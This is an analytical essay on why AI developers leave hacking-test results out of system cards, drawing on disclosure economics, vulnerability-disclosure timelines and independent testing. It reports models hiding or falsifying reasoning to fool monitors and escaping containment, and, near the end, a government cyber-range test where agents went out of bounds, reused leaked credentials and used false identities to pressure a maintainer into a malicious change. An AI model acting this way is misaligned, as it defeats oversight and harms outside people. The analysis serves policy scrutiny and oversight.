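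The second leak concerned information that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published in full. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy monitors. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

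According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI had already announced on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It had also disclosed that it paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The new information was how widespread the doubts were among people with inside knowledge, and their claim that researchers had no technical solution.

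The account deserves some caution because the sources are anonymous, Mills doesn't say how many people "many employees" means, and worried people have more reason than others to call a reporter. She also gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the models escaped their restrictions or under what conditions. However, two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and neither company's reply, as she reports it, denies the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a delay in training a recent model to allow for more security work, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

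Both companies had publicized good news about unreleased models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that OpenAI had used another to help generate proofs for hundreds of problems. Outsiders could therefore examine the models' mathematical work, but they had only a news story and two short replies about the failures to contain the models.

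## What can be inferred when a result is missing?

When a system card contains no hacking result, readers have to decide how suspicious to be. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since about 1980, usually one in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do. They first concluded that buyers should assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Later they identified common situations in which that assumption is too harsh. In one of these situations, a reader can calculate how much suspicion is reasonable.

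### The unraveling argument

Suppose every developer has tested its model and given it a risk score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible), with all scores equally likely. Every developer wants its model to look safe. Each can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot lie about it.

If only developers with scores below 0.2 publish at first, the silent ones have an average score of 0.6, and outsiders assume each of them scores 0.6. A developer with a score of 0.3 then looks twice as risky as it is, and it can correct this by publishing, as can every other silent developer below 0.6. Once they have all published, the average among those still silent rises to 0.8, which gives developers between 0.6 and 0.8 a reason to publish too. The average then rises to 0.9, then 0.95, until the only developer that might still be silent is one with a score of exactly 1. Economists call this unraveling.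 Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who may conceal but not misreport facts about his product, and noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument. The salesman may also be vague, but if he claims only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a sensible buyer concludes that it doesn't exceed it by much. The salesman gains nothing from vagueness because the buyer always assumes the least favourable reading. A reader who followed the same rule would take Google's "cannot rule out" verdict on Gemini 4 Argon to mean that the model had almost reached the threshold.

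The proof depends on the strong assumption, which Milgrom states openly, that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can't check this claim.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. By the same rule, a reader of a card with five hacking tests would treat any unlisted test as at least as worrying as the most worrying listed one. This is a decent starting point, but it works properly only if the tests are comparable, and a puzzle is not comparable to a simulated company network.

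### When publishing has a cost

Unraveling also requires that publishing itself not harm the developer. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens if publishing harms a company by a fixed amount, c. In the risk example, a developer at the cut-off score t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t + c equals the average score of the silent developers, (1 + t)/2. This gives t = 1 − 2c. If publishing is as bad for the developer as looking 0.05 riskier, developers with scores above 0.9 stay silent. If it is as bad as looking 0.1 riskier, developers with scores above 0.8 stay silent.

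Every developer in this example has run the test, so every missing result is a high score. But a missing result isn't a sign of bad faith, because the developers would have published if doing so had no drawbacks. Publishing might reveal a trade secret that helps a competitor, or a detail that helps an attacker.

Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* suggests that companies may report some accounting numbers late because the cost of disclosing them falls over time. AI developers could likewise publish hacking results late, since an attack that is dangerous to describe today may be harmless to describe once the software's makers have fixed the flaw. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) says a later paper by Verrecchia found that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. By the same reasoning, a developer has less to lose by leaving out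 a cyber range result based on only ten attempts than one based on many.

Smith mentions that the theory is often criticized for assuming that publishing has the same downside whatever the result. This assumption fits hacking poorly, because the details of a successful attack are much more useful to criminals than the details of a failed one. The downside therefore probably grows with the model's ability, which makes the most capable models the most likely to have missing results.

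### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information that would affect the company's share price but not its future earnings. Trade secrets can't explain this. Dye's explanation was that shareholders can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* calls this pooling, because sellers with bad enough information stay silent along with sellers who have none.

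The risk example shows how large the effect is. Let p be the probability that a developer has a result. Outsiders know p but not which developers have results. Developers that have a result publish it if their score is below a cut-off, t.

1. The silent group contains the developers without a result, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and have an average risk of 1/2. It also contains those hiding a result, who make up a share p(1 − t) and have an average risk of (1 + t)/2.
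2. The average risk in the silent group is therefore (1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt)).
3. A developer with a score of exactly t looks the same whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0.
4. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

The share of silent developers that are hiding a result then works out at 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Score above which it stays silent (t) | Developers that publish | Silent developers hiding a result | Silent developers whose model is in the riskiest 5% |
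|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

As testing becomes more common, developers publish more, but a missing result also becomes more likely to be one the developer has withheld. When 96% of developers have results, only a sixth of them withhold those results, but they make up four fifths of the developers that publish nothing.

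Outsiders can't observe p, but they can count how many developers publish. In this example, the share of developers that publish equals the share of silent developers that are hiding a result, whatever p is. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, three of seven companies published hacking scores. By this rule, about 43% of the other four, or one or two companies, had scores they didn't publish. Meta, one of the four, had run tests without publishing scores. This is weak evidence for the rule, because seven companies is a tiny sample and the rule holds exactly only if all risk scores are equally likely.

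The cut-off is also an upper limit on the average risk among developers that publish no result. Smith notes that, in Dye's theory, no other publication policy would make this group look worse on average. If three quarters of developers have results, the average risk behind a missing result is at most 0.67, whatever rule developers follow. Assuming that every missing result hides a disaster therefore overestimates the risk on average.

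### Making developers say whether they tested

Suppose developers had to state truthfully whether they had run a hacking test, but could still keep the score private. Outsiders could then tell which of the silent developers had tested. In theory, those developers would publish their scores, because they could no longer pass for developers without a result and the original unraveling argument would apply to them. For developers that hadn't tested, outsiders would assume a score of 0.5, instead of the 0.67 they would assume without this rule when p is 75%.

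The statement is hard to check. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, observe that firms without a result would like to prove that they have none, but assume that a private auditor can't find out whether a firm has one. A government has a better chance, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. An auditor of an AI developer may also have a better chance than Polinsky and Shavell assume, because a large hacking test uses a lot of computing power and leaves records.

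The statement would also weaken the incentive to test. This example assumes that a developer cares only about how risky it looks, and that p is 75%. If developers don't have to state anything, one that hasn't tested has an apparent risk of 0.67. If it runs a test, it scores below 0.67 two thirds of the time and publishes the score, which averages 0.33 in those cases. Otherwise it publishes nothing, and its apparent risk stays at 0.67. Its apparent risk after testing therefore averages 0.44, which is 0.22 lower than if it hadn't tested.

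Once developers have to say whether they tested, readers expect a score of 0.5 from a developer that didn't. They also expect 0.5 on average from a developer that did, because it ends up publishing its bad scores along with its good ones. Testing no longer improves a developer's reputation on average, so the developer has no reason to pay for a test.

A legal duty to publish all results has the same effect. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. A duty to disclose lets buyers infer that a law-abiding seller who publishes nothing has not tested.

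Polinsky and Shavell analysed firms that pay to learn how risky their products are. In their analysis, a duty to publish the results reduces what firms gain from testing, though firms still gain something because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm's gain under the duty is exactly half of society's, so firms test too little. The duty gives customers any bad results that firms find, but it also leads firms to produce fewer results, including good ones. Society can be better off with or without the duty, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

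Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to requiring sellers to disclose information. His main worry was that voluntary disclosure leads them to spend too much on gathering it. Few people think AI developers test too much for hacking ability, so the concern about too little testing seems more relevant here.

Developers do have other reasons to test, because they need to know what a model can do before choosing its safeguards, and most large developers have promised in their safety frameworks to run tests. The disincentive is probably strongest for optional searches. For example, a law that required companies to report only the break-ins they knew about would have given Anthropic a reason not to search its old test runs.

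One remedy is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to publish would be desirable if the government could perfectly control testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test with a heavier rider or to test the durability of the brake cables. A rule requiring one particular hacking test would probably produce results for that test and little else.

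Outsiders can also draw conclusions from a decision not to test. Polinsky and Shavell assume in their main analysis that firms know nothing about their own risk before testing, but AI developers know a lot because their engineers use the model for programming every day. If a company with an impressive programming model announces that it hasn't tested for hacking ability, outsiders should assume a higher risk than average. This makes skipping the test less attractive, but it complicates the case for a duty to publish. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better.

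### Are audiences suspicious enough?

All of these calculations assume that outsiders interpret silence correctly. There is evidence from the laboratory and from cinemas that many people don't.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and how much senders withheld depended closely on those expectations.

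Film studios sometimes release a film without first showing it to critics, a practice called cold opening. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) puts the proportion at about one film in ten. In *To Review or Not to Review*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box-office revenue. The same three economists note in a companion paper that these films tend to be worse than average, so a careful moviegoer would avoid them. Fans tended to be disappointed, which suggests that some bought tickets without realizing that the missing reviews were a bad sign.

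Studios choose which films to hide from critics, so some of the extra revenue may reflect differences between the films, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier draft, also called *To Review or Not to Review*, contains some evidence against that explanation. Across 856 films, it found a 15% gain in domestic revenue but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. If the hidden films had simply been more popular, they should have sold more DVDs too. More likely, people had heard about the films' quality by then. The draft also estimates that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead, and the full unraveling argument needs many more.

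In the risk example, if outsiders ignore silence completely, they assume every silent developer has a risk score of 0.5, so every developer with a score above 0.5 keeps quiet. When p is 75%, 60% of the silent developers are hiding a result, and the average risk among silent developers is 0.65. When p is 96%, 92% are hiding one, and the average is 0.73. Outsiders therefore underestimate the risk of silent developers most when nearly everyone tests, which is roughly the situation among the largest AI companies.

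Security specialists and bloggers who compare each system card with the last are far more likely to notice an omission than film audiences or laboratory volunteers are. But while moviegoers find out whether a film was bad by watching it, readers of system cards rarely learn what a missing result was, so they get very little of the feedback that made receivers in the experiment more suspicious.

### How well does this fit hacking results?

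The theory assumes that a developer always wants to look less risky, which fits hacking poorly. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a dangerous product sells badly because it harms the customers, but AI-assisted attacks mostly harm other people. Security teams also pay for models that are good at finding flaws, so a high hacking score can help sell a model. OpenAI, for example, included hacking scores in its launch figures for GPT-6 Cyber.

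Dye's theory doesn't easily explain OpenAI's early warning about Astra's hacking ability. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the test results existed, so the theory predicts that OpenAI would stay silent. OpenAI may have wanted a reputation for candour, or thought the warning would make Astra sound impressive, or both. Smith reports a similar problem in finance, where managers disclose bad news more often than such theories can explain. He suggests that they may want to seem forthcoming or may fear lawsuits.

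A company may leave out a hacking result because the score is embarrassingly low. It has a commercial reason to do so if its new flagship model is worse at hacking than a competitor's, and the omission would look the same as one that hid a dangerous ability.

Some developers may want to hide both very weak and very strong results. Smith cites a 1990 analysis by Alfred Wagenhofer of a firm that wants to look successful, but not so successful that someone else acts against it. In some outcomes, the firm publishes only moderate results. An AI developer is in a similar position if customers ignore weak models and governments restrict very strong ones.

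Suppose, as an invented example, that hacking ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that 75% of developers have a result, and that they publish only scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Models without a published result then have an average ability of 0.5, the same as all models. But 36% of them are above 0.8 and another 36% are below 0.2, compared with 20% of all models in each range. A missing result here doesn't change the best guess about a model's ability, but makes a very high or very low ability much more likely.

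Developers also choose which tests to run and how to report them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a regulator could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. A verdict such as "below Critical" is close to a pass/fail result. Almost every model released before 2026 would have passed, so readers would have learned very little from the verdict. Raising the standard here would mean lowering the threshold or setting several thresholds between harmless and Critical.

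The chance that a result exists also differs a lot between developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly test their flagship models for hacking ability before release, so if a score is missing, the company probably has it and chose to leave it out. Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a company clearly has the information, and that Dye's theory is more likely when outsiders can't tell whether it does. By that reasoning, Dye's theory applies better to minor updates and to companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish little about their testing. A missing result from one of these companies is weaker evidence that it is hiding something, but the model could still have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested for.

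### Observations that would separate the explanations

For a single release, outsiders can look for signs that fit one explanation better than the others.

| Explanation of the gap | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The developer ran no test | The release is a minor update or a weaker relative of a tested model, and a list of the tests run doesn't include hacking |
| The result was embarrassingly weak | The company published the same test for the previous model, and outsiders later score the new one below its competitors |
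| The result was alarming | The company limits access or tightens security without a full explanation, and outsiders later score the model far above its predecessor |
| The test no longer distinguished strong models | The previous model scored close to the maximum, and the company has added a harder test |
| The details would help attackers | The company publishes a general verdict, gives officials or auditors the details, and releases more once the flaws are fixed |
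| The result wasn't ready | It appears within a few weeks, whether it is good or bad |

Actions that cost a company money are stronger evidence than its explanations. A developer is unlikely to keep a profitable model from most of its customers without a reason. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the company may be restricting the model as a precaution after unclear test results, or may lack the computing power to serve everyone.

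Comparing many releases would give better evidence. Researchers could run the same hacking tests on models released with a hacking result and models released without one, comparing each model with others from the same few months. If developers leave gaps for reasons unrelated to the results, the two groups should score about the same. If developers hide alarming results, the models with gaps should score higher. If they hide embarrassing results, those models should score lower. If they hide both, the two groups should have similar averages, but scores should vary more among the models with gaps.

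This might not take a large study. In Dye's example with p at 75%, models with published results have an average risk of 0.33 and those without have an average of 0.67. About ten models in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. The real difference may well be smaller, though. The researchers would also have to choose the models without regard to which ones they already suspected.

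## When is there good reason to withhold a hacking result?

A "hacking result" can mean the fact that a developer ran a test, the headline score, the method, or the vulnerabilities the model found. A good reason to withhold one of these often doesn't apply to the others. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld nearly all the flaws the model had found in real software but published scores and the gist of the prompt it used.

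| Published item | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What a customer gains | What a regulator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Almost nothing | A reason to ask for the result | Evidence that the developer looked | A record to request |
| Headline score | A hint about which model to use | A sense of how urgent patching is | A way to compare products | A check on the developer's risk rating |
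| Method | Possibly a recipe | A way to search its own software | An idea of whether the score applies to its own use | A way to judge the elicitation |
| Vulnerabilities | Targets, until users install a fix | A list of things to fix | A warning to update | A view of which sectors are exposed |

A developer should nearly always disclose that a test took place, since attackers learn almost nothing from that fact. A test on a military network might be an exception.

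Scores are nearly as safe to publish. An attacker could use them to choose a model, but could usually learn the same thing by trying the models on sale, and can't use the score of a model they can't get. Defenders gain more from scores because they have to decide how fast to patch before attackers have the same tools. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave this as the reason for speaking publicly about Mythos Preview, arguing that the security industry "needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon."

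### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

There is wide agreement that newly found vulnerabilities should stay secret for a while. Security researchers have a standard procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's makers and sets a deadline, then publishes the details when the deadline passes, sometimes even if no fix exists. The secrecy gives the makers time to write a fix, and the deadline keeps them from delaying it indefinitely.

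The usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in software from Google and other companies, had allowed 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Anthropic's limit for Mythos Preview's findings was 90 days plus 45.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied the procedure in the model's first month. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues discussed most of them only in the abstract. They conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify".

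As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the document, but changing one character of the document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the code first and the report on the flaw once the secrecy period ends, so anyone can then check that they match. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each code covers the project's name, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. A match proves that Anthropic already had that exact report when it published the code, but not that the flaw is real. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing the report, in which case the public sees only the code, a date and the word "withdrawn".

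By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in 680 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. Human review was the bottleneck. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws, and many confirmed flaws were still unreported. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

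Anthropic has missed some of its own disclosure deadlines. In June, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still secret after 90 days. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that disclosure of some serious flaws was overdue, and gave maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension may protect users of the unpatched software. But Anthropic had also promised to support its April claims with evidence by these deadlines, so outsiders had to wait longer for it.

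The case for keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is also getting weaker. It depends on nobody else finding the flaw in that time, and Anthropic reports that different parties are finding the same flaws more often as models improve. As an invented example, if someone else has a 2% chance of finding the flaw each month, the chance over three months is about 6%, which is tolerable. If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month chance is about 49%.

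Keeping details secret for extra time after a patch is also becoming less useful, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it fixed. Silvanovich argues that they can now do this almost immediately, and that the waiting period creates "a false sense of secrecy". In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

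Both organizations are therefore shortening their deadlines. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026, and plans to cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, makers will get 30 days for flaws rated critical or high and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. Project Zero rejects setting deadlines by severity, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

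A shorter deadline protects people only if fixes come faster or users find another way to protect themselves. If neither happens, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Similarly, software companies told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet a deadline, which is one reason it is moving to shorter deadlines in stages. Anthropic will allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

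Unpatched flaws are a very good reason to withhold details temporarily, but they don't justify withholding the score. In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on about a thousand open-source projects and reported that it took full control of ten fully patched targets. They published the number without naming the targets.

### Methods, trade secrets and national security

A detailed method could help attackers more than a score would. But Anthropic's method was simple, so there was little to withhold. Carlini and colleagues put a program in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of the model filtered out reports of trivial problems. Anthropic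 engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

Attackers will soon think of a method this simple themselves, and a developer can do far more to prevent misuse by limiting access to the model than by withholding the method. A developer with much better custom tools would have a stronger case for keeping the tools' code private. It could still disclose that the model used such tools, the token budget and the number of attempts.

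Some AI laws also let companies redact trade secrets. Training techniques and custom tools can be valuable to a competitor, so there can be good reason to withhold them. A score is commercially sensitive mainly because it might compare badly with a rival's, and the public has no reason to protect a company from that.

Confidentiality may also benefit customers. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and restricted what they could share about their findings. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman saying that the partners had initially asked for confidentiality. Presumably they didn't want others discussing security flaws in their systems. But a small firm outside the programme may run the same vulnerable software. US Representative Josh Gottheimer made this objection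 in a letter to Anthropic, writing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic relaxed the terms in May.

National security is a good reason to keep some findings secret. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government. A list of which agencies had which flaws would help foreign spies, but publishing the model's score on a commercial company's test would reveal nothing about those agencies. Outsiders can't check a claim that depends on classified information, so the national security argument is easy to overuse unless someone independent of the developer can see the evidence.

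The risk of contamination justifies withholding a test's tasks and solutions, but not its scores, which don't reveal the answers. Carlini and colleagues avoided contamination by having Mythos Preview look for previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorized. Such a test is hard to repeat, because once Anthropic publishes a flaw, later models may have been trained on it.

### Do alarming headlines punish candour?

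A company that publishes an alarming result may face accusations of scaremongering, while a competitor that publishes nothing escapes them. Even before Mythos, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Such reactions give companies a reason to withhold a result, but not a sufficient one, because the public would lose the results it most needs. Companies can reduce the risk of misleading headlines by publishing the test conditions and a comparison with older models alongside the score.

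Silence also might not help companies' reputations much. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. If he is right, people who discovered that a company had hidden an alarming result would trust it even less.

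### The dispute over Mythos

Critics of the Mythos announcement complained, by contrast, that AI companies exaggerate danger because it makes their products sound powerful. According to Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*, Sacks posted that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf". Sacks added that the company would have a serious credibility problem if the threats did not materialize.

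It's fair to hold Anthropic to its predictions, but an absence of attacks would be hard to interpret. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could fix flaws first. There would be few attacks if this worked, but also if the danger had been exaggerated. TechCentral reports that on 11 May Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. That supports the general warning, although it doesn't show that Mythos was unusually dangerous. TechCentral also found security professionals who had for months or even years been using AI to find more bugs than they could handle.

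In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, meaning how often a reported flaw turns out not to be one. She also argues that by presenting the restricted release as a public service, Anthropic could avoid even a limited release for independent evaluation.

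The launch post did contain some relevant evidence. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, because a separate tool confirms the kind of memory error they were looking for. They also described a 16-year-old flaw there that earlier automated tools and human reviewers had missed. That example is impressive, but Khlaaf was asking for a systematic comparison, such as how many flaws conventional tools would find in the same programs for the same money. Without one, readers can't tell whether finding several important flaws in FFmpeg was a good return on the roughly $10,000 Anthropic spent.

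Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws, but human reviewers had checked only 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, which is a measure of how accurately the model rated flaws, not a false-positive rate. The small number of reviews led to the Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, but the main problem was how Anthropic chose the reports. It sent reviewers the findings that looked most severe, and those may not resemble the rest. If it had chosen the 198 at random, the 89% would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

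Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Sacks or Khlaaf directly. Its dashboard answers part of her objection, because the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which implies that 5.8% were false positives. Readers should treat the figure with some care:

- It covers only about a sixth of the candidates. Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, made the same point about an earlier figure of 90.6%, which came from 1,752 reviews when the models had produced 23,019 candidates.
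- Anthropic prioritizes flaws that seem serious, so the reviewed findings are still not a random sample.
- The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they matter little in practice.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower sign of impact. By that measure, Mythos was useful for finding flaws well before anyone could verify the larger totals. Khlaaf was right about what was missing in April, and the dashboard still has no comparison with conventional tools. But maintainers have fixed hundreds of the flaws Anthropic reported, which weakens the claim that Mythos was only a sales pitch.

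The announcement could still have been good marketing. On 28 May, seven weeks after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic said it would widely release models of similar hacking ability within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The company credited better safeguards, and kept the version with fewer restrictions for vetted users. A company might have done this whether it had exaggerated the danger or had found a real one and then learned to manage it. Evidence about how well the safeguards work would help show which is true.

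### Tiered disclosure

A developer with good reason to withhold something from the public can still give a fuller version to people who can check it. In tiered disclosure, everyone gets a summary, and governments or vetted researchers get more detail. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a version of this for companies' home governments.

In the public summary, the developer could state why it withheld each score, who has seen the full result, and when it will reconsider. It could also publish a hash of each withheld result, as Anthropic does for flaws, so that nobody could quietly change the result later. The developer would have to add a long random string to each result before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash all the likely scores and see which one matched.

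Other developers may need details that would be dangerous to publish, such as those of a new method for defeating safeguards on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, much as security researchers report flaws. Because the developers are rivals, each could share a problem only when it suited it, so the arrangement would need an agreed trigger and deadline for reports.

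Giving vetted researchers access to a model doesn't give them access to the developer's results. Anthropic's wider programme offers security teams three tiers of access, all of which include its most capable models, and Glasswing's members will join one of these tiers (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers can use this access to test a model independently, but not to learn the score Anthropic chose to leave out. Those who do see unpublished results need permission to say publicly whether the developer's summary is fair, even if they can't reveal the details. If the developer also chooses the researchers, it should publish its selection criteria, because it could otherwise exclude its critics.

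Governments can receive the most sensitive material, but they need staff who can understand it and systems secure enough to store it. The material also has to reach the right officials. Financial regulators had been pressing privately for access to Glasswing's findings, according to The Next Web, and the US Treasury, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are now among those monitoring the risks together. A government with its own hacking operations may prefer to keep some flaws secret and unpatched, so officials responsible for cyber defence should receive the reports too.

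Withholding hacking results may leave the public knowing little while officials and large companies learn a lot. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems. Officials could reduce the imbalance by announcing which reports they have received and whether the public summaries match them. Otherwise, the public can't tell whether officials checked a report and found it accurate or never read it.

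## What has independent testing added to what developers publish?

In 2026, outside testers broadly agreed with developers about how good frontier models are at hacking. Their most useful findings were about how the models behave. One government test ranked two OpenAI models in the opposite order from OpenAI's own test, and in another, models tried to deceive real people. Outside testers also tested Chinese models whose developers had published little or nothing about dangerous abilities.

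### 122 runs with open internet access

In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. It gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful hacking.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and was using false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, then reviewed them all. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in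 a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs. If the runs had been independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that Sol's run also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. The 10 out-of-bounds runs look more like one episode with several offshoots. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The Mythos 5 rate of 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would go out of bounds elsewhere.

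OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins by their own models. AISI's findings were new because the targets included people as well as computers. AISI had never seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people, and nobody had instructed the model to do it. Anthropic couldn't have found the episode when it searched its own test runs that month, because AISI had run these tests.

AISI was also reporting its own mistakes. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It published this seven days after the alert, about as quickly as Anthropic had published its own breaches.

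### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better behaved than Sol. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Socket, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

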